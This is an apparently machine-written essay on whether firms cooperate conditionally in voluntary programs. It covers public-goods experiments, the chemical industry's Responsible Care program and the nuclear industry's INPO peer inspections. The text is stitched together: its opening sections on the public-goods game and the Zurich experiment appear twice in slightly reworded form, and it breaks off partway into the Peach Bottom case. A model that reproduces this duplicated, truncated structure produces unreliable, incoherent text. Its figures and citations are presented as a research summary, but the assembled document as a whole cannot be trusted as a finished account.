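# Do firms cooperate when their rivals do? Evidence from voluntary industry programs

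## Conditional cooperation and the three ways a firm can treat a voluntary program

In a voluntary program, firms pledge to do more than the law requires, such as cutting toxic releases or opening their plants to inspectors from other companies. Industry associations run some of these programs, governments run others, and the two run some jointly. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013), a review of research on environmental programs, traces the idea to Japan in the 1950s and dates its worldwide spread to the 1990s. By 2010 the most widely adopted program, an environmental management standard called ISO 14001, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries.

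An old reason to doubt that voluntary programs achieve much is that each firm gains from its rivals' restraint whether or not it shows any itself, so each would rather leave the effort to the others. Laboratory experiments give some reason for hope, because many participants practise conditional cooperation, which means they contribute to a common good because, and to the extent that, others do. Whether firms do the same matters wherever competitors promise restraint that no law requires, as the companies that train the most capable AI models now do.

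### The public-goods game

The standard experiment is the linear public-goods game. In its most common form four players receive 20 tokens each, and each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a joint project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put nothing in. If $g_i$ is the contribution of player $i$, that player ends the round with

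$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

Suppose the four players give 4, 6, 8 and 5 tokens. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so they finish with 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2. The player who gave the least finishes with the most. If the fourth player had given nothing instead of 5, the payout would have dropped to 7.2 each, but that player would have finished with 27.2 instead of 24.2.

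A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Each of the four players earns 32 if they all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the holdout earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. So a player who cares only about money always does best by free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing.

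### What players do

Most people give something, but an ordinary round doesn't show why. Someone who gives 10 tokens might be matching what she expects the others to give, or might give 10 regardless. To distinguish the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had each player fill in a table showing what she would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens (21 rows). Each player also named a single unconditional contribution. A random draw then picked one member of each group. Her table determined what she gave in response to the unconditional contributions of the other three, so any entry could cost real money. The players also knew that they would play only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

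The players were 44 students in Zurich, none of them in economics. Half (22) were conditional cooperators, whose schedules rose with the others' contributions. Thirteen, about 30%, wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted no category.

The label "conditional cooperator" slightly overstates how cooperative these students were. Only four students matched the others exactly, and 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries exceeded what the others gave. Most conditional cooperators gave more when the others gave more, but still gave somewhat less than the others did.

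Forty-four students is a small sample, but the broad pattern has held up. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern, with free riding frequent and substantial unconditional giving very rare. It is less clear how many of these people should be called cooperators, because the 2001 rule requires only that a person's contribution schedule rise reliably. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports a Hungarian online survey of 265 people in which 80% met that requirement. About 43% of all respondents matched the others exactly, while another 14% never gave more than the others and at least sometimes gave less. The money was imaginary and nearly half of the respondents got at least one of two comprehension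 questions wrong, so I wouldn't rely on the percentages.

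## Conditional cooperation and the three ways a firm can treat a voluntary program

In a voluntary program, firms pledge to go beyond what the law requires, for example by cutting toxic releases or opening their plants to inspectors from other companies. Industry associations and governments run these programs, sometimes jointly. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on environmental programs, Potoski and Prakash (2013) trace the idea to Japan in the 1950s and its worldwide spread to the 1990s. By 2010 the most widely adopted program, the ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, had 250,000 participating facilities in 155 countries.

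Voluntary programs may achieve little, because each firm gains from its rivals' restraint even if it shows none itself and would therefore rather leave the effort to them. Laboratory experiments give some reason for hope. Many participants practise conditional cooperation, which means they contribute to a common good because others do, and contribute more when others contribute more. Whether firms do the same matters wherever competitors promise restraint that no law requires, as the companies that train the most capable AI models now do.

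### The public-goods game

The standard experiment is the linear public-goods game. In a common version four players receive 20 tokens each, and each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a joint project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including those who put nothing in. If $g_i$ is the contribution of player $i$, that player ends the round with

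$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)$$

Suppose the four players give 4, 6, 8 and 5 tokens. The project then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so they finish with 25.2, 23.2, 21.2 and 24.2, and the player who gave the least has the most. If the fourth player had given nothing instead of 5, the project would have paid each player only 7.2, but the fourth player would have finished with 27.2 instead of 24.2.

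A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, losing 0.6 whatever the others do, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. If all four players give everything, each earns 32, compared with 20 if nobody gives anything. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the one who holds out earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. So a player who cares only about money always does best by free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing.

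### What players do

Most people give something, but an ordinary round doesn't show why. Someone who gives 10 tokens might be matching what she expects of the others, or might give 10 regardless. To distinguish the two, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each player to fill in a 21-row table with what they would give for each average contribution the other three might make (0 to 20 tokens). Each player also named a single unconditional contribution. One randomly chosen member of each group then gave the amount her table specified for the average of the other three's unconditional contributions, so any entry could cost real money. The players knew that they would play only once, so nobody could profit from building a reputation.

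The players were 44 students in Zurich, none of them studying economics. Half of them (22) were conditional cooperators, whose schedules rose with the others' contributions. Thirteen, about 30%, wrote zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted no category.

The label "conditional cooperator" slightly overstates how cooperative these students were. Most of them gave more when the others gave more, but still gave somewhat less than the others did. Only four students matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of the conditional cooperators' entries exceeded what the others gave.

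Forty-four students is a small sample, but the broad pattern has held up. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the main pattern, free riding was frequent, and substantial unconditional giving was very rare. It is less clear how many of these people should be called cooperators, since anyone whose schedule rises reliably qualifies under the 2001 rule. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports a Hungarian online survey of 265 people in which 80% passed that test. About 43% of all respondents matched the others exactly, while another 14% never gave more than the others and at least sometimes gave less. The percentages deserve little weight, because the money was imaginary and nearly half of the respondents got at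 least one of two comprehension questions wrong. The distinction between matching and under-matching is more important, because it may explain what happens when people play the game repeatedly.

### Why contributions decay

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compiled data from 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, players began by giving 49% of their tokens and gave 2.4 percentage points less with each round.

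Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline in contributions to under-matching. They had 140 students fill in the contribution table and play ten rounds in groups that changed each round, stating what they expected the others to give before seeing each result. By the 2001 rule, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. In simulations of the ten rounds, contributions stayed near their starting level of 8 tokens when every player exactly matched what they expected of the others, but fell much as they had in the laboratory when players followed the students' own schedules.

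Under the average schedule, players gave roughly 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 times whatever the others gave. If everyone gives 8 and expects the same again, everyone next gives 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Real players revise their expectations more slowly, so the real decline is gentler. The average also includes the free riders' zeros, so it exaggerates how far conditional cooperators' giving would fall on their own, but it would still fall as long as they give a bit less than they expect from others.

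Burton-Chellew and West think this interpretation overstates players' kindness. They argue that many players start out unsure what pays and learn from experience that giving doesn't. They found that contributions fell faster in smaller groups and in games with a lower return per token, where players can more easily notice what their own giving costs them. They also looked at games in which giving everything is best for both the individual and the group. Contributions in those games started at about 66% of the maximum, which confusion explains much more easily than generosity or greed. The analysis uses group averages, so it can't identify which individuals were confused, but it weakens the case for treating every rising schedule as evidence of reciprocity.

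If confusion accounts for much of the giving in laboratories, firms should give less than students do, because a company presumably has a fair idea of what its own pollution controls cost. If under-matching accounts for the decay, a program should erode once members see one another falling short. Both accounts predict that contributions will drift down unless something else, such as punishment, sustains them.

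### From tokens to factories

Cleaner air, the obvious common good in an environmental program, fits the game poorly because most of the benefit goes to people living nearby and little to rival firms. Two other goods fit better.

The first is a shared reputation, the public standing of an industry, which one member's accident can damage for all. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite finance research on how such damage spreads. One drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' stocks by 1%, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Governments can add to the damage. The US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not work out which firms had contributed to them.

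The other benefit is avoiding regulation. If lawmakers decide that a program makes new rules unnecessary, every firm in the industry avoids the cost of those rules, whether or not it joined.

A firm's contribution is the money and management time it spends on keeping the pledge. Signing takes little of either. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter reports the group's total contribution after every round. In an industry, anyone can read the membership list, but few people can see what members do to keep the pledge. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as the remedies. Without them, a firm that wants to match its rivals' effort knows little more than which of them have signed.

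Membership also brings private rewards, which the basic game leaves out. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, model voluntary programs as clubs that give members a reputation benefit outsiders can't share and also produce a public good on which anyone can free ride. Suppose that in the token game the pledge is to give 5 tokens and the right to advertise membership is worth 4. An honest member loses 3 on the contribution (5 × 0.6), gains 4, and comes out 1 ahead whatever the others do. A member who signs and gives nothing comes out 4 ahead. A program can therefore have many members even if none of them is reciprocating. If the sponsor doubles the pledge to 10 tokens, an honest member loses 2 overall. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, see this tension between attracting members and upholding standards in the programs of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

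### Three responses

A firm can reciprocate, joining and doing the work because comparable firms are doing so, and reducing its effort if they reduce theirs. This is the conditional cooperation studied in laboratory experiments, applied to firms. It implies that a firm's effort should follow its peers' effort.

A firm can also join a program without changing its conduct. This is symbolic participation, a form of free riding. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, studied free riding in WasteWise, an EPA program on waste. Potoski and Prakash point out that some firms, especially small ones, join under pressure from customers and then lack the staff or knowledge to deliver, so a lack of results doesn't always mean bad faith. Audits would expose these firms but wouldn't make them any more able to comply.

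A firm can also join for regulatory relief, meaning fewer inspections, milder enforcement or postponed rules. According to *Calling All Volunteers*, a handbook chapter on environmental self-regulation, firms seek better relations with regulators in the hope of preferential treatment later. That hope is more realistic in some countries than in others. Potoski and Prakash report that relief was an important reason for European firms to join the EU's environmental management scheme. In the US, the law forbids many agencies, including the EPA, to grant relief in return for participation.

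Regulatory relief differs from avoiding new regulation in who benefits. Relief such as less frequent inspections goes only to a program's members, and a firm can want it regardless of what its rivals do. When the whole industry avoids a new rule, firms outside the program benefit too, so every firm has a reason to let others do the work.

A firm can also have more than one of these motives. One that joins for relief may make deep cuts if the regulator checks and none if it doesn't, so a fall in pollution doesn't by itself show why the firm acted. The ideal evidence would be a contribution table showing how much effort the firm would make at every level of effort by its peers, but field researchers see something closer to a single row. Firms can also move together because they are responding to the same scandal or regulator rather than to each other, and researchers need separate statistical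 tests to distinguish this from reciprocity.

### Who joins, and why it matters

Even the simpler question of whether a program changes its members' conduct is hard to answer, because firms that join tend to be different from the start from those that do not, a problem called self-selection. Suppose plants with new equipment cut emissions by 6% a year and plants with old equipment by 2%, with or without the program. If only the plants with new equipment join, members' emissions will fall 4 percentage points a year faster than non-members', even though the program has no effect.

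Comparing members with non-members can also understate a program's effect. Heavy polluters under public attack may have the most to gain from joining, in which case members would look worse than non-members even if the program works. For ISO 14001, Prakash and Potoski argue in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* that the appeal is greatest for middling performers and weaker for both leaders and laggards. The comparison could then mislead in either direction, depending on whether leaders or laggards are more common among non-members. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash analyzed about 3,700 US facilities and concluded that joining ISO 14001 improves compliance with government regulations. That conclusion is reliable only to the extent that their analysis separated the effect of membership from the effect of whatever led those facilities to join.

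Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as plant size or past emissions, but not for a manager's attitude. One solution is an instrument, a variable that shifts participation but affects the outcome in no other way. For example, a regulator might mail invitations to a randomly chosen half of all plants, and 40% of the invited plants might join, compared with 10% of the rest. If emissions then fall by 3 points more on average in the invited half, the extra 30% who joined must account for the whole difference, which is an average of 10 points (3 divided by 0.3) for each plant that joined because of the letter.

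The weakest assumption is that the letter affects emissions only by leading plants to join the program. Plants may also read a letter from a regulator as a warning that mandatory rules will follow if voluntary action fails. Some might then cut emissions without joining, and the calculation would attribute the effect of the warning to the program.

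## Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

Researchers have applied most of these methods to Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety and pollution program. It is a good test because the program required no outside checks on its members for more than a decade, while federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases.

### Bhopal and the industry's shared reputation

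In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman called it an issue for the whole industry, and the public seems to have agreed. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000). Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

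King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called this situation a reputation commons. Barnett and King summarize the argument and then test it. The commons exists only where observers can't judge each firm by its own conduct, so a careless firm suffers only part of the harm its accidents cause.

To measure that cost, Barnett and King collected 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For 735 companies with chemical operations, they calculated how much each share price differed from its expected path in the five days after an accident at another company. An average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their stock market value before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five years after it, which gave chemical companies a much larger stake in their rivals' safety.

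### Codes without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. A company that wanted the association's lobbying had to join the program, so joining was weak evidence that it wanted to cut pollution.

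Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered neighbors and emergencies, pollution, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), employees' health, distribution, and how suppliers and customers handled products. They prescribed practices but left emission levels to each company. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

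Each year a member assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the program's first decade, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another. It offered help to members that fell behind, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

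The only remaining pressure on companies was embarrassment. At regional meetings, chief executives of leading companies pressed those whose companies lagged behind. Each company heard what its peers said they were doing and had to account for itself in front of them, so conditional cooperation could in principle take hold, although they were all relying on self-assessments.

Outsiders had even less information. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe two checks by the Public Interest Research Group, a US advocacy organization. In 1992 the group telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able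 to share the required information. The association had introduced a voluntary peer review in 1996, but the reviewers examined management systems, not emissions or compliance with the law.

### Members' emissions from 1987 to 1996

Economists who doubt such programs expect companies to sign up and then shirk. Other scholars think that shaming, new norms and sharing good practices can change how companies behave without formal penalties. King and Lenox tested the two views using data on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

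The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, the US public register of toxic releases reported by each plant since 1987. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the thresholds at which federal rules require companies to report accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

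They also had to allow for the fact that big plants release more than small ones and that some products are dirtier to make than others. For each sector $j$ and year $t$, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant $i$ with size $s_{it}$, measured by employees:

$$E^*_{it} = \alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}\,s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}\,s_{it}^2$$

A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this prediction, then standardized. If plants with 200 workers in some sector typically release 50 toxicity-weighted units and one of them releases 70, its excess is 20 before standardization. A company's score is the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more. Because plants are compared within their sector, a firm doesn't score worse merely because it makes a dirty product.

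Larger firms, better-known firms and firms more specialized in chemicals joined Responsible Care more often, and all of these had more to lose if the industry got a bad name. But firms that polluted more than similar firms in their own sector also joined more often, as did firms in dirtier sectors. They may have wanted to learn from cleaner companies, or to be able to say after an accident or in a lawsuit that they had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox also allow that members may only have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully.

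They then compared how quickly members' and non-members' relative emissions improved after 1990. Their first model allowed for differences in size, sector, visibility, specialization and current emissions. In it, members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on the standardized scale. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes.

The second model added fixed effects, which give each firm its own baseline and so remove lasting differences between firms, whether or not they were measured. For example, a firm with old equipment might improve by 2 points a year while other firms improve by 3. If it joins in 1993 and keeps improving by 2, the first model can attribute the 1-point gap to the program. Fixed effects compare the firm's rate after joining with its rate before, and because the two are equal, the estimated effect is zero.

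With fixed effects, a company that belonged throughout 1990 to 1996 has no years outside the program to compare with. Only firms that joined or left in that period provide information about membership, and there were few of them. The estimated gap between firms widened from 0.045 to 0.070, but its standard error nearly tripled, and King and Lenox could no longer rule out zero at the usual 5% level. When they repeated the analysis plant by plant, the gap shrank to 0.009. The result lost significance partly because the estimate became less precise, and that loss doesn't establish that the program was harmless.

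Because few firms joined or left, King and Lenox ran a further test that included 1987 to 1989, when the association existed but the program didn't. This gave long-standing members years both with and without Responsible Care. They measured improvement as the yearly percentage fall in each firm's total weighted emissions. With fixed effects, the rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 12 percentage points among non-members and about 1 point among members, a significant difference. The plant-level results were more favorable to the program, but members still gained less, with an increase of about 11 points compared with about 19 for non-members.

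King and Lenox conclude that opportunism outweighed whatever informal pressure members put on one another. Symbolic participation would produce this pattern, but members would also have improved more slowly, even with honest effort, if they had overstated their emissions in 1990 or had already made the easy cuts. The program may also have directed public attention to the companies outside it. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too. Non-members don't appear to have used others' work as a reason to relax.

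### A firm's other plants as instruments

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that it is hard to draw conclusions from either of the two main models, because the first doesn't correct for self-selection and the second depends on few firms. They also distrust the production figures King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output had dropped by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the federal form.

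Their solution relies on the fact that a company decides on membership for all its plants at once, while each plant has its own emissions. For example, if local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, meeting the program's pollution code costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work. Dow is then more likely to join. If it does, its plant in Louisiana belongs to a member company for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If emissions there then change, the program is a plausible cause.

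The instruments for each plant therefore describe the firm's other plants. They include the share of those plants' pollution that federal technology standards already cover, how dirty their branches of the industry are, and the kinds of neighborhoods they are in. The method would fail if Dow applied what it learned in New Jersey to its plants in Louisiana, because emissions there would then fall whether or not Dow joined Responsible Care. The instruments passed the usual statistical tests, but these tests mainly detect instruments that give conflicting estimates and could miss a flaw that all the instruments share.

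About a quarter of the plants belonged to firms with no other plants. To include them, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used as instruments the firm's membership in the previous year, its membership before the program existed, and participation in its branch of the industry. These instruments look less convincing, because whatever kept a company in the association last year, such as cautious management, might well affect its emissions this year too.

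An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. In a simple regression, this measure was about 20% higher at members' plants than at others. With the instruments, the estimate dropped to between 3% and 5%, which suggests that most of the gap came from the kind of plant that joined. The 95% confidence interval ranged from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase.

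The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants, owned by 1,759 firms, over the same years. It reports that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, and pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so on this estimate joining offset about four years of progress. The published estimate lies outside the draft's interval, so the result depends heavily on the sample and the specification. Neither version found a sizable cut in pollution, and that shared result deserves more weight than the published estimate.

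A program could still help if a core of committed firms cut pollution while others took advantage of them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft found little sign of such a core. The program's effect didn't vary significantly with the size of the plant or the firm. Dirtier plants responded somewhat better than clean ones, but the program significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

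### Accidents

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that offshore drillers regulate themselves on the model of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran write in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that no one had yet tested whether the program prevented accidents. They matched plants to federal records of accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their data cover 2,963 plants and 304 such accidents between 1988 and 2001.

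Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for other plants. But members' plants were also larger and dirtier on average, so the raw comparison is little evidence of the program's effect. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants as an instrument for membership. Federal rules required firms to cut these pollutants anyway, which made the program's pollution code cheaper to accept. Equipment that cuts them, such as an incinerator that burns fumes before they leave the plant, does not stop a worker from falling or a reactor from overheating. The argument is reasonable, though a company that rebuilds a unit to meet an air standard might also make it safer, and that improvement would be wrongly counted as an effect of Responsible Care.

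By their estimate, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the program and had 1.32 with it, a drop of 69%. For accidents that involved process safety or breaches of standards related to the program's codes, the estimated drop was 86%, from 6.70 to 0.95. This subset of accidents can't outnumber all accidents, so the estimates of what would have happened without the program must be rough. Both reductions are significant only at the 10% level, and the estimated reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant.

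The published version adds an estimate that uses no instrument and compares members' plants with non-members' plants that looked about equally likely to belong. The estimated reduction is 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main figure. Even this smaller reduction would prevent about seven accidents a year across the 1,037 participating plants. At $26 million in property damage per accident, that would save roughly $180 million a year.

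On these estimates, the results for safety and pollution diverged. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits to a company. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can often prevent accidents by paying closer attention, with help from workers, who want a safe plant. Cutting toxic releases tends to require new equipment, and where the law doesn't restrict a chemical, releasing less of it may earn the company nothing. The chief executive's signature and the regional meetings were ways of getting managers' attention, so they were better suited to improving safety.

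If this explanation is right, a fall in accidents is weak evidence of conditional cooperation among members, because a company that profits from its own safety has reason to improve it whatever its rivals do.

The gain may not have lasted, either. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early joiners, or that the rest of the industry caught up. The original estimate was also imprecise and may have been too high.

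### Compulsory audits from 2005

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002 companies had begun to distance themselves from the program, and laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The association responded with third-party certification, in which an auditor independent of the firm and the association checks each member's conduct. It made certification compulsory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete the first audit. According to Barnett and King, new leaders also reportedly disciplined some lax members.

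If the lack of outside checks was the program's main defect, members should have improved relative to other chemical companies after certification was introduced. A difference-in-differences comparison tests this. For example, if members' emissions fell by 10% after the change and non-members' by 8%, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of 2 percentage points, not 10.

In the version published in 2019, Vidovic and colleagues followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. In their 2013 draft, emissions fell at both members' and non-members' plants. Members' plants were dirtier throughout, and the relative pace of decline did not change after 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on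 safety.

The most likely reason is that a company can pass the audit with unambitious goals. Auditors visit headquarters and plants to confirm that the company has a system for setting goals, assigning responsibility and checking progress. Timing may also have mattered. The association approved the requirement in 2002, and if some members began preparing at once, a comparison that starts in 2005 would miss part of the effect.

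Audits of management systems have a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 reduced pollution more than uncertified plants. The contrast is puzzling because the association modeled its own certification on that standard. Companies generally choose ISO 14001 for themselves, whereas the association imposed certification on all its members at once, so self-selection may explain some of the standard's apparent success, even though both studies tried to correct for it.

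The program is still compulsory for all the American Chemistry Council's manufacturing members, according to the council's *Responsible Care® Companies Achieve Trifecta of Record Safety Performance* (2025). Members must also renew their certification every three years and publish performance data, according to *Chemical Responsible Care*, by the certifier BSI. They can have the program's own management system certified or combine it with ISO 14001 in a single audit. In February 2026 the Canadian chemical association agreed to make the US model its members' only route to certification (American Chemistry Council, 2026).

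The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 14% cut in greenhouse gas intensity, with nearly 1,200 facilities under outside audit. The council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), published in July, reports a third straight year of record-low injury rates. These figures cover only members, and in the earlier studies emissions fell at members' and non-members' plants alike, so we can't tell from a decline among members what the program contributed. Intensity can also fall while total emissions rise, if output grows fast enough.

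### What members gave one another

The program did help the industry's shared reputation. Barnett and King found that in the years after Bhopal, an average accident lowered other companies' share prices by about 1.1%, and that this effect became negligible once Responsible Care existed. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less harm to the rest of the industry. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so members were providing a common good on which other companies could free ride.

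The time since the Bhopal disaster was not significant when added to the analysis, which is evidence against fading memories as the explanation for the change. Fading memories would also be expected to soften the reaction to every accident, whichever firm had it.

Barnett and King think communication made the difference. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved a center that put emergency crews in touch with chemical experts. After touring a local Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his old fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. Investors who expected neighbors and officials to react more calmly to an accident would have had less reason to sell shares in other chemical companies. This explanation is an inference, because they didn't measure how much any company communicated.

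If the resource that chemical companies share is their reputation, Responsible Care could help the industry without making plants cleaner. Publicity cannot replace fish lost to overfishing, but a chemical association, as King and Lenox observe, can protect its members by changing what people think of the industry. A company could therefore contribute to the shared reputation by opening its plants to visitors and answering questions, while doing nothing about its emissions. Studies of pollution would count that company as a free rider, even though it was doing its share to protect what mattered most to its rivals, the industry's reputation.

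Why members kept paying for a benefit that outsiders received for free is less clear. Chemical companies buy much of their material from one another, and some scholars believe that large companies use their position as customers to make suppliers join, but Barnett and King know of only a few anecdotes that support this. King and Lenox suggest that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it benefits from joining whatever other companies do. Such a company would contribute without being a conditional cooperator.

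## Peer inspection among nuclear power operators

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit based in Atlanta. INPO sends inspectors, many of whom work for other utilities, into every plant. Responsible Care, by contrast, went more than a decade without outside checks or effective penalties.

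Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO has no legal power over the utilities, which pay for it and whose chief executives sit on its board. It has about 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

### From the plant visit to the chief executives' meeting

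The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which looked to INPO as a model for offshore drilling, described INPO's evaluations in 2011. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site watching people work, and another week or two writing up and reviewing its findings. INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years.

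The plant's operator must then explain how it will fix each problem, and INPO checks on poor performers more often. INPO also posts useful lessons, without naming the plant, on a private website for the whole industry.

Each site receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. At a conference held most Novembers, INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives (26 in 2011) every site's grade in a private room. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. Players in the standard token game, by contrast, learn only their group's total contribution.

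Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants, told the outlet that he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. INPO apparently led him to pay more attention to the reactors.

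### Insurers and the regulator

Besides embarrassment, the need for insurance gives executives a reason to meet INPO's standards. GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer sponsored by the utilities. NEIL covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a reactor is out of action. Camacho reports that insurers still consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. The commentator Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively compulsory.

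Nuclear operators answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as to their insurers. The NRC is the federal agency that licenses reactors, and it can shut them down or fine their owners. INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant. Since 1990 the NRC has required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's reports, but they may not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action.

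INPO's work has brought the industry some regulatory relief. In 1982 the NRC reduced one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing similar and more comprehensive evaluations. The concession was small, since the agency carried out roughly 6,000 routine inspections each year. In 2026 the NRC was again planning fewer inspections, and its chair cited the industry's strong safety culture as a justification.

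The public sees almost none of INPO's findings. INPO told GAO that publishing them would make utilities defensive, less candid, and likely to aim for bare compliance. That is plausible, but secrecy makes it hard to know whether anyone acts on the findings. NRC staff told GAO that their inspectors usually knew about significant problems already. Yet a watchdog group that obtained some of the secret reports found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

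### Peach Bottom

One case is unusually well documented. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board of Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The utility's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988), which made INPO's confidential dealings with the company public.

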